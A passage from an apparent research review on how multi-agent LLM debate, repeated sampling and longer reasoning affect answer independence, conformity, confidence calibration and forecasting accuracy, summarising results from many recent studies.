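After twelve exchanges, three debating agents carried barely more independent information than one. Using contested questions somewhat exaggerates this loss of independence, because the agents start out unusually different and some would drift together simply by answering again. The control agents faced the same questions, so the comparison with them allows for this, and they still amounted to between 1.7 and 2.1 effective voters.

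The difference is smaller across all questions with a reference answer. For each model, debating groups had 1.07 effective voters after three exchanges, compared with 1.27 to 1.62 in the control. Copies of one model tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong, so their answers were not very independent even without debate.

The first exchange removed roughly 60 to 75% of the independence lost by the twelfth, if the starting value is taken as three. After that exchange, no agent changed its answer again in 90% of the Qwen groups, 88% of the Gemma groups and 70% of the Llama groups. The Qwen figure is only 10 points above the control, where 80% of groups also stopped changing at that point, presumably because many had agreed from the start. The gap is much larger for Llama, where only 14% of the control groups had settled.

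Later exchanges mostly reinforce the existing result. Between the sixth and the eleventh, the debating groups moved by about half a percentage point while writing some eight million tokens. By the twelfth, 94 to 99% of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control.

These later rounds still remove useful information. An agent that holds out after the first exchange is a warning that the question is hard or the majority's case is weak, but after twelve exchanges hardly any holdouts are left. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why accuracy in debates often rises and then falls. In its account, the agents offer useful criticism in early rounds, while they are still fairly independent, but later rounds add little criticism and make the agents more correlated.

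The first exchange also influences agents early in their turn. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had read the others' messages and forced them to answer before they wrote any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answer in a debate, this forced answer already matched the new one in 65% of cases for Qwen, 52% for Llama and 49% for Gemma, compared with 22%, 35% and 13% in the control. Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers' messages therefore elaborates a choice they have already made.

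### Unanimous and wrong

Losing independence would matter less if debate made the shared answer much better. In an ideal deliberation, the agents would pool everything they know and all adopt the best-supported answer. They would then always be right or wrong together, so the effective number of voters would be one. A low effective number therefore doesn't prove that the debate failed, and it has to be considered alongside accuracy.

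Accuracy barely improved. Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three exchanges with a simple majority vote on the round-1 answers. Debate raised accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen and by the same 1.2 points for Gemma. Llama went from 77.3% to 77.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. (The comparison leaves out numerical questions and any question on which an agent gave an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as mistakes would have produced an apparent gain of about three points, because most of them occurred in round 1.)

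Unanimous wrong answers were more common in the debate than in the control for all three models. They rose from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 percentage points for Gemma. Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions after debate, so about nine in ten of its errors were unanimous, as were 86% of Llama's. Looking for disagreement among the agents would not have caught these errors.

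The wrong answers mostly came from majorities that were already wrong in round 1. When the round-1 majority was wrong, debate ended in unanimous support for its answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% and 43% in the control. Among groups that split two to one and later became unanimous, the initial majority's answer won 73 to 83% of the time. The panel in the earlier example whose dissenter switches is one of these groups, and its answer should be assigned the probability that the round-1 split supported.

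The results after twelve exchanges are in the same direction but much less precise, because they come from only about 45 groups per model. Debating groups were unanimous and wrong on 40 to 57% of contested questions, compared with 9 to 21% in the control.

### How much of the convergence is herding?

Agents also change their answers when nobody influences them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these changes from those caused by peers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those questions, each agent reconsidered its round-1 answer in three separate runs, once on its own, once after seeing the other agents' answers, and once after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

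This gave 5,200 cases, which Hao and colleagues sorted according to what it took to change the answer:

| What happened | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37% |
| Kept its answer alone, took a peer's after seeing answers only | 960 | 18% |
| Took a peer's answer only after also seeing reasoning | 487 | 9% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 3% |

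Only the 960 cases in the second row clearly look like herding. They make up 29% of the agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Counting every agent that changed its answer after seeing peers' answers would have given 2,436, but more than half of those also changed when reconsidering alone.

The table can misclassify changes in both directions. An agent that kept its answer in one solitary run might have changed it in another. On a harder set of science questions, two identical runs without peers gave different answers 22% of the time, so some of the 960 were probably second thoughts that happened to match a peer's answer. An agent that wavered alone might also have yielded to its peers, but the table counts it only as wavering. The size of the first row also depends heavily on the model. On the same exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it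 reconsidered them alone, compared with 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Agents that yielded gained a right answer more often than they lost one. Of the 960, 349 went from a wrong answer to a right one, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. A wrong agent can be corrected only if a peer has the right answer, and about half of the wrong agents that had held firm alone had no such peer. After adjusting for how many peers backed each agent's original answer, Hao and colleagues found that agents adopted a right answer in 33% of cases where a peer had one and gave up their own right answer in 24%.

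Seeing peers' reasoning made individual agents more accurate on the disputed questions, where they were right 45.9% of the time, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But it did not improve the majority vote over all 4,900 questions, which was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Peer reasoning turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

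Agreement on questions without a correct answer can't come from correcting mistakes, so these questions offer another way to look for herding. In the Qwen debates of Batra and colleagues, agreement exceeded the control's by the most on moral trade-offs (37 points) and public policy (34 points). Batra and colleagues also separated the reasoning in peers' messages from the bare answer. About two thirds of the messages' influence on Qwen came from the reasoning and the rest from the answer, so the agents weren't just following the majority. But an agent that repeats an argument it was persuaded by adds no new evidence.

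### Agents that yield without being persuaded

An agent may state the majority's answer while still computing its own. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify Spain, though the word never appears in the conversation. The agent answered once alone, then again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

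Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in 8% of the time, compared with 25% for Gemma 4 E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B. As each agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou examined its internal state with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a state disposes a model to produce. They measured how often the original intermediate step (here, Spain) ranked among the top 100 words, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity.

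Among agents that gave in, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma and 0.03 for Llama. When the experimenters hid the agent's own earlier answer, the difference was between 0.25 and 0.43 in all four models. So the agents were still working out the first step of the correct answer while stating a wrong one, and not just rereading their earlier answers.

In the two Qwen models, pushing the internal state towards the original step brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when the push was towards an unrelated entity. Pushing towards the original step had no measurable effect in Gemma or Llama.

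Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. For example, it can represent Spain because the question calls for it, without otherwise preferring Madrid to Rome. The peers were also scripted and repeated one sentence, which is a cruder form of pressure than a debate. When copies of the models debated freely, only Llama had enough agents that gave up a right answer for the effect to be tested. Those 29 agents also showed traces of the original step.

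In the free debates, Ni and Zou counted the answers that agents' internal states favored as votes and compared them with the stated votes. In the first round after the independent answers, the stated votes were at least as accurate in every model. Reading internal states may help detect hollow agreement, but so far it doesn't reliably produce a better answer.

The experiment also shows that a small choice in the debate prompt, whether agents can see their own earlier answers, can decide whether they hold out or herd. Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%, whereas Llama gave in somewhat less often.

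### Right answers abandoned

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, give a more pessimistic account of what happens when agents yield to one another. They tested ten different panels of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, over two exchanges. On common-sense questions, the majority answer after debate was less accurate than a vote on the independent answers in all ten panels, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It was also less accurate in seven panels on a broad set of exam questions and in four on school mathematics. The largest fall was 12 points on the exam questions, from 40% to 28%, in a panel of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error.

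More agents abandoned right answers than corrected wrong ones, and the losses were larger in the second exchange than in the first. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce these changes.

This seems to contradict the finding of Hao and colleagues that corrections slightly outnumbered losses. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Hao and colleagues looked only at disputed questions, on which 37% of the initial answers were right, so there were more mistakes to correct than right answers to lose. Wynn and colleagues counted every question, including many that stronger agents had already answered correctly. Their panels also mixed models of very different ability, which exposed strong agents to weak arguments. And they had no reflection control, so agents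 may have abandoned some answers because they reconsidered them, not because of the debate.

### A tipping point for agreement

Neither experiment explains why groups lock in so fast. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a model from physics that was developed to describe how magnets align. Take a choice between two options and let m be the group's lean, from −1 if everyone picks one option to +1 if everyone picks the other. In a simplified form, the lean in the next round is

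m(next) = tanh[(λzm + h) / T]

Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, z is the number of other agents it reads, h is its own preference, and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how random each answer is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

When m is small, tanh hardly changes its input, so each round multiplies the existing lean by about λz/T. A chance lean fades if this ratio is below 1 and grows until nearly everyone agrees if it is above 1. For example, if agents have no preference of their own and start at 55 to 45, a ratio of 0.5 brings the split to about 51 to 49 after two rounds. A ratio of 4 brings it to 69 to 31 after one round and 95 to 5 after two. In panels of three to ten agents, chance makes the transition between these outcomes gradual instead of sharp.

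Okawa's debates behaved broadly as the formula predicts. Agents picking stocks ended up favoring American companies, and GPT-3.5 agents judging responses from different models ended up favoring those written by GPT-3.5. At low temperature, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two exchanges, while at higher temperatures they resisted it. Combining different models, or agents running at different temperatures, also weakened the consensus.

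Temperature is an imperfect test of herding, however, because at a low temperature copies of one model tend to give the same answer even if they never communicate. The estimates of λ are more direct because they come from how groups moved between rounds. On a task of assigning jobs to male or female names, the estimates were clearly positive for DeepSeek and slightly negative for the GPT models, so the threshold may matter a great deal for some models and very little for others. In the controlled tests, agents also saw only one another's choices and had no arguments to evaluate.

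### When yielding is reasonable

Yielding can be the right response to evidence. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others because others may know better, from normative influence, where they follow to fit in. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) points out that people who follow earlier choices can be updating their beliefs rationally. If agents yield because others may know better, they should yield more when they are unsure.

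Agents generally do herd. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured how consistently seven models answered a question over 50 or 100 samples, then had a simulated user suggest a different, wrong answer. On economics questions, models switched 10% of the time on average when all their samples had agreed, and 38% of the time when they had not. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 29% and 40%. The pressure came from a user, not peers, but *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a similar pattern in groups, where models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest.

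Uncertainty doesn't explain all the yielding, since models still yielded in 10 to 29% of cases where all of a model's own samples had given the same answer. Yielding in those cases is not always a mistake, because a model can be consistently wrong.

Following a majority makes sense only if the majority tends to be right. Hao and colleagues varied how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. Agents ended up right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. An agent that follows its peers this closely will do well on questions where most agents are right and badly on those where they share a misconception.

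Even reasonable agents can reach an agreement that is worth only one vote. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time and know this about one another. Two say yes and one says no. The dissenter sees that two equally reliable agents disagree with it, so it should lower its confidence in no from 70% to 30% and switch to yes. Each of the others has one agent with it and one against, so it should stay at 70%. All three now say yes at 70%, and none has made a mistake. But if each agent treated the other two's matching answers as new evidence in the next round, it would wrongly move to 93%.

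## Does thinking longer without other agents have the same effect?

Thinking longer alone has only partly the same effect as debate. A model that reasons for longer on its own may state higher or lower confidence, and whether it becomes overconfident depends largely on how much its accuracy improves. Drawing more independent samples doesn't raise the vote share. Models that reread and revise their own answers have become more confident in some experiments and less confident in others. Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents were about as confident after revising alone as after debating, so high stated confidence doesn't require discussion.

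### Longer reasoning

Users of some models can cap reasoning with a token budget. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied this budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors label many statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The model had to guess the label of each statement.

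With the labels scored from 0 to 3, the model's average guess was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set of questions, about how strongly experts believe that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. These budgets allow only about 300 words of reasoning, so both increases came from going from no reasoning to brief reasoning.

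By contrast, accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget.

Lacombe and colleagues call this excess "overconfidence", but it differs from overconfidence as defined earlier. The correct answer in their test is the experts' label, which records how strong the experts judged the evidence to be, and a statement labeled medium confidence may well be true. The model also gave no probability that its own guess was right. The experiment shows that a little reasoning led the model to overestimate how sure experts are, but the model could still have been well calibrated about its own answers.

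Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, measured a model's confidence in its own answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trap questions, such as whether all A being B and all B being C means that all C are A. Depending on the condition, they told the model to answer directly, write two or three sentences first, work step by step, or try several approaches and check its work. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence in the table is the sum of their reported accuracy and overconfidence.

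| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

In these figures, overconfidence was worst with no reasoning and about half as large with the most reasoning, although Hiremath and Hiremath argue that more reasoning can make a model overconfident. Confidence started so high that it could barely rise, while accuracy improved a great deal. The only increase in overconfidence, from a few sentences of reasoning to step-by-step work, is small enough to be chance with so few questions.

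The paper's argument rests on expected calibration error, which it reports as between 0.015 and 0.104 for this model. Those values can't be right, because expected calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and that difference was at least 0.245 in every condition. The rest of the evidence is also weak. Only 42% of replies were usable, and the model may have been less likely to give a usable number when it was unsure. The experiment tested a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, only without reasoning.

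Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning improved calibration. They compared six open models that reason at length with counterparts that don't, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons across six sets of questions. (The published results for two of the six are identical in every column, which suggests a copying mistake, so the count may be slightly off.)

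They also cut the reasoning off at regular points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model answer immediately. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the reasoning was available. On one set of factual questions, the calibration error of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 0.359 with no reasoning to 0.195 with all of it. Accuracy rose only from 45.7% to 49.1%, so most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence.

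The content of the model's reasoning seems to have mattered more than its length. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and second thoughts, leaving only the argument for the final answer, accuracy stayed at about 50% but calibration error went back up to 0.341. This edit also shortened the text, so it doesn't fully separate content from length. In another test, adding the word "Wait" to make models continue past their natural stopping point did not reliably improve calibration.

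The result also depended on how models were asked to report their confidence. In the main experiment, they chose from ten labelled ranges, such as "Likely" for 60 to 70%. When models gave a number instead, three of the four reasoning models tested had a higher calibration error than their counterparts on the harder of two sets of factual questions.

### Why the results differ

Differences in whether reasoning makes answers more accurate explain much of the disagreement. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it raised accuracy only slightly and calibration error much more.

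Confidence probably rose on both sets. If the models were overconfident throughout on GPQA, a 10.8-point gain in accuracy and a 5.5-point fall in calibration error mean that average confidence rose by about 5 points. Calibration still improved there because accuracy rose twice as much.

Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Longer reasoning therefore made the models more overconfident on these questions, but this set excludes any justified rise in confidence, which would be on questions that the models got right. Averaged over all questions, calibration improved with more effort.

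How much a model can gain from thinking longer depends on the task. It can work out a sum by reasoning, but not a date it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without access to sources and found that more thinking did not consistently make them more accurate. Some models used the extra reasoning to support a wrong first answer with invented details. But the task can't be the whole explanation, since the models Yoon and colleagues tested became better calibrated on factual questions while their accuracy hardly changed.

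Studies also differ in whether the model or the experimenter decides when to stop. A fixed length may be too long for one question and too short for another. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra reasoning became counterproductive at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. A model that decides for itself tends to write more on questions that are hard for it. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. Comparing long answers with short ones therefore confuses the effect of length with the effect of difficulty, as it does with debates. Yoon and colleagues avoided this by cutting the same reasoning short at different points.

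Forced reasoning can also affect stated confidence and vote share differently. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used the same "Wait" technique on small models solving mathematics problems and found that their answers varied more as the reasoning grew longer. More varied answers usually lower the leading answer's vote share, whatever confidence the model states.

A well-calibrated model can still give very different probabilities before and after thinking. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between the chance that a model can solve a question, which it can estimate beforehand, and the chance that the answer it reached is right. A model that solves 60% of a type of problem could correctly estimate a 60% chance of success before it starts, then assign 95% to solutions that passed its checks and 10% to those that failed.

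Few results cover newer models. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) tested GPT-5 with no reasoning and with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question, and found that the model's stated confidence was better calibrated with reasoning. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and two settings can't show whether calibration would get worse again with much longer reasoning.

### More samples

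In self-consistency, each new sample helps measure how often the model gives a particular answer but provides no new evidence about whether that answer is true.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. Over n samples, the wrong answer will get close to 80% of the votes, with a typical error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

| Samples | Typical error in the vote share | Chance that the wrong answer gets more than half the votes |
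|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 points | 97% |
| 100 | 4 points | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | almost 100% |

After 1,000 samples, the vote share is a very precise estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but not of how likely that answer is to be correct. The majority vote is practically certain to pick the wrong answer, whereas a single sample would have been right one time in five.

The same arithmetic helps when the model gives the *right* answer 80% of the time. Whether an 80% vote share is calibrated therefore depends on how often each of these two situations occurs, and drawing more samples won't show how often. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) requires all the options to be calibrated at once. When the votes split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the four options must be right 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time, respectively.

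When more samples change the leading answer's share, they tend to lower it. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the leading share averages 75% with three samples, since one answer must get at least two votes. It averages 62% with 11 samples and 54% with 101. A small sample makes the model look more decided than it is, and further sampling corrects this. In debates, by contrast, the leading share usually grows because the agents converge.

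A vote share can be stable but badly calibrated. In Ding's test on GPQA, GPT-4.1's most common answer had an average share of 89% over 50 samples but was right 48% of the time. Ding repeated the test on 48 of the questions, with 20 samples each and a standard prompt, and got the same two percentages.

Reasoning before each answer reduced overconfidence more than extra samples could. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step on GPQA instead of answering directly, the majority answer was right 58% of the time instead of 52%, while the average vote share barely changed (79% compared with 80%). The vote share therefore exceeded accuracy by 21 points instead of 28, though the accuracy gain was only borderline significant.

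For some models, a high vote share isn't a sign that an answer is more likely to be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small Qwen and Llama models on hard science questions. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least, and the paper doesn't explain why.

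Vote share predicts correctness better across a wider range of tasks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that answers with higher vote shares were more often right across 36 combinations of models and datasets. It still treats the share as a measure of how strongly a model favors an answer, not the probability that the answer is correct.

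Vote shares can also understate accuracy. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that they often did so on trivia and school mathematics, but often overstated accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The mathematics result makes sense if the errors are mostly random slips. A model that slips 30% of the time, with a different wrong result each time, gives the right answer only a 70% share, but that answer will win nearly every vote. A misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly, which can give that answer a high share. Within a single set of questions, the match between vote share and accuracy also differed between independent samples and debates, so an 80% share can indicate a different accuracy depending on which method produced the votes.

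### Rereading one's own answer

When a model revises its own answer, its input includes what it wrote before. Five matching answers in a chain of revisions are therefore weaker evidence that the model has a strong tendency to give that answer than five matching independent samples, because the model may only be repeating what it has already written.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) measured this tendency. A model answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. Showing the first answer also increased the model's confidence. The test involved outside advice, so it doesn't show how often a model would change its answer without new input.

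Rereading does not always raise a model's confidence. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, predicted that confidence would rise with every revision but did not find this. Three models answered 15 questions each and then responded to four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. From the first turn to the fifth, stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's change was statistically significant. When the models instead answered the same question five times in separate conversations, confidence changed by 0.6 points or less.

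Confidence on factual and technical questions was already 98 to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise. Claude's confidence fell mainly on the open-ended questions, where it went from about 87% to 78%. One of the possible follow-up questions was what the model was most and least confident about, which may have prompted some of the doubt.

Harshavardhan also reports large changes in calibration error, but these are not credible. Gemini's calibration error supposedly fell from 0.327 to almost zero between the first and second of its separate conversations. The two conversations used the same question and shared no history, so nothing could have caused an improvement. The fall more likely came from a scoring problem.

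*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) did find growing overconfidence in two small models, Llama 2 7B and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The models answered exam questions, wrote feedback on their own answers and revised them over several rounds. The paper reports that calibration error rose over the rounds and that high-confidence answers became less accurate. Part of the rise in Llama 2's calibration error must come from its accuracy, which fell over the rounds when it revised without step-by-step reasoning.

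The result is hard to interpret because they measured confidence by token probability, which Kim and Kang found depends heavily on the preceding text. An answer that already appears in the prompt may become more probable simply because the model can copy it. The difference from Harshavardhan's results could come from the measurement, the much older models or the requests for feedback.

The effect of thinking longer may also depend on whether the answer changes. In *SGIC* (2025), a model repeatedly revised answers it had based on retrieved documents, without becoming more certain. Its average uncertainty stayed roughly level for answers that remained right or remained wrong, and rose for answers that switched between right and wrong.

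Mei and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model read the original reasoning and give a new confidence score without changing the answer. Average calibration error rose slightly with a neutral prompt but fell when they asked the model to look for flaws, most clearly on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, became more overconfident after rereading and gave nearly twice as many scores between 90 and 95%.

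Rereading affects a group differently from debate because it ties each agent to its own earlier answer rather than to the others'. This is probably why agents in Batra and colleagues' reflection control stayed much more independent than those that debated.

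## What happens when models deliberate about real future events?

Real forecasts are the most direct test of whether deliberation improves probability estimates. Researchers can score each estimate against what happened, and a model can't have memorised an outcome that became known only after its training ended. The few experiments so far have found small gains in some set-ups and small losses in others, and most stop after one or two exchanges.

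### One exchange on 202 questions

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes/no questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended before the questions appeared. The agents worked in groups of three, and in round 1 each gave a probability independently. In round 2, each agent read the other two agents' forecasts and reasoning, and was asked to update its own forecast but told not to feel obliged to change it. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

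Some groups mixed the three models and others had three copies of one. Gemini also condensed comments by Metaculus users into three pieces of background for each question. For a question about US jobless claims, one piece gave recent claims figures, another covered layoffs and business surveys, and the third broke the claims down by state. In some groups every agent read all three pieces, and in others each agent read one.

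| Group | Background | Log loss, round 1 | Log loss, round 2 | Change | p-value | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Mixed models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 | −0.008 |
| Identical models | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 | +0.007 |
| Identical models | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 | +0.001 |

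Mixed groups improved and identical groups got slightly worse, but all the changes were small. A fall of 0.020 in log loss is about what a forecaster gains by giving 61.2% instead of 60% to the outcome that occurs. Only the improvement for mixed models with shared background was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and Schneider and Schramm did not correct for making four comparisons. With a standard correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0125, that improvement would not be significant either.

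Among groups of identical models with shared background, the Gemini groups account for nearly nine tenths of the overall rise in log loss, although each model handled only about a third of the questions. Log loss rose by 0.052 for Gemini, by 0.009 for GPT-5 and not at all for Claude. With split background, the GPT-5 and Claude groups improved slightly. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.04 or more in the identical groups.

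Splitting the background was meant to test whether agents benefit from pooling what they know. It couldn't, because the background was of little use. Agents that received it were not significantly more accurate in round 1 than agents that received none.

There was also no reflection control, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Telling agents that they are part of a group may also affect accuracy. In *FutureSim* (2026), copies of DeepSeek V3.2 that could see a crowd forecast were slightly more accurate than copies working alone, but they already had this advantage before any information passed between them, possibly because their instructions mentioned competing agents.

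Calibration curves, which plot forecasts against how often the events happened, showed no systematic change from round 1 to round 2. This is weak evidence that calibration stayed the same, because if 20 forecasts are near 80%, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by 9 points, which could hide a moderate rise in overconfidence.

The scores are weak evidence of an extremity shift. In all four conditions, log loss varied more across questions after the exchange, which would happen if forecasts moved away from 50% and earned both smaller and larger penalties. But Schneider and Schramm do not report how far the forecasts were from 50%, and the models revised their forecasts only once, so the results don't show the effect of further rounds.

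### Different documents for different agents

Agents that start with the same material may have little new information to share. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each agent some documents that the others lacked. The paper's first version tested this on 375 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price reflects how likely they think each event is.

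The InfoDelphi system ran three copies of GPT-5.4 mini as agents. It gave every agent the half of the documents most relevant to the question and divided the rest among them, so that each also had documents the others didn't. In round 2, the agents read one another's forecasts and reasoning and revised their own forecasts. The system then averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to confident agents.

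| Arrangement | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent, no documents | 0.201 |
| One agent reasoning step by step, all documents | 0.216 |
| Average of five samples, all documents | 0.221 |
| Standard debate, two rounds, all documents | 0.202 |
| InfoDelphi, round 1 only | 0.206 |
| InfoDelphi, two rounds | 0.178 |
| InfoDelphi, three rounds | 0.196 |

Standard debate beat the average of five independent samples by 0.019, even though its agents were copies of one model and had the same documents. This is more encouraging than Schneider and Schramm's result for identical models. But a single agent with no documents did as well as the debate, so the debate may mainly have corrected errors caused by misleading documents.

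InfoDelphi did clearly better than standard debate, scoring 0.178 against 0.202 (lower is better). It scored 0.196 when it took a plain average of the agents' forecasts, as standard debate does, and 0.193 when it kept its usual weighting but gave every agent all the documents. Most of the advantage therefore appeared only when agents had different documents and the more confident ones counted for more.

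The third round appears to undo almost two thirds of the gain from the second, which would fit the idea that long debates do harm, but the difference may be noise. When Li and colleagues ran the two-round version three times, its score averaged 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so 0.196 is within one standard deviation of the average. The benefit of the first exchange is better supported, since round 1 alone averaged 0.208 in the repeated runs. That benefit was about as large for DeepSeek V3.2 (0.184 to 0.163) and much smaller for Llama 4 Scout (0.209 to 0.204).

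*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adapts the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates after seeing feedback from the panel, to language models answering Metaculus questions. The procedure allows up to five rounds but stops once the standard deviation of the forecasts falls below 10 points, so deliberation length is again confounded with question difficulty.

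Exchanging reasons mattered more than exchanging numbers. When Li and colleagues let agents see one another's forecasts without the reasoning, the Brier score was 0.211, slightly worse than with no exchange. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, so they learn nothing by sharing their probabilities and have to share the facts to find out whether the connectors match.

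*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 revise sets of forecasts on related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or by at least 5%. When the model was given only the forecasts and the logical rules connecting them, its Brier score worsened by 4.0%. When it was also given the reasoning behind each forecast, its score improved by 5.8%, though the two prompts differed in other ways too. Simply averaging ten independent forecasts for each question improved the score by 6.6%.

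The agents' forecasts converged quickly in Li and colleagues' experiment. When all agents had the same documents, or when the system assigned documents at random, one exchange cut the variance between agents by 90 to 92%. Under InfoDelphi's usual allocation, the variance fell by 73%. But random allocation still scored 0.188, close to the usual allocation's 0.178, so a panel can lose nearly all its disagreement and still forecast fairly well.

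Two of the paper's examples show large corrections. In the first, three agents put the chance that Gemini 3.0 would come out on November 28, 2025 at 93 to 97%, because they knew it had launched on November 18 and misread "on" as "by". After reading one another's reasoning, all three dropped to 3%. In the second, agents estimated the chance that a cryptocurrency sale would attract over $1.8 billion at 86%, 12% and 3%, then moved to 11%, 8% and 8%. The first agent lowered its estimate because the other two had cited a dashboard showing $1.39 billion in commitments. But the agent at 12% had also cited a page showing that the market had already resolved to "No", so the documents contained the answer and the case is weak evidence that debate improves forecasts.

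A revised version of the paper uses 250 Polymarket questions, with documents checked for such leaks, and 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. Agents now exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not probabilities. InfoDelphi's Brier score was 13% better than the strongest alternative's on the Polymarket questions and 18% better on FutureX. These scores include a correction that Li and colleagues fitted to those Polymarket questions and applied unchanged to FutureX, so FutureX is the fairer test.

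### Calibration and discrimination scored separately

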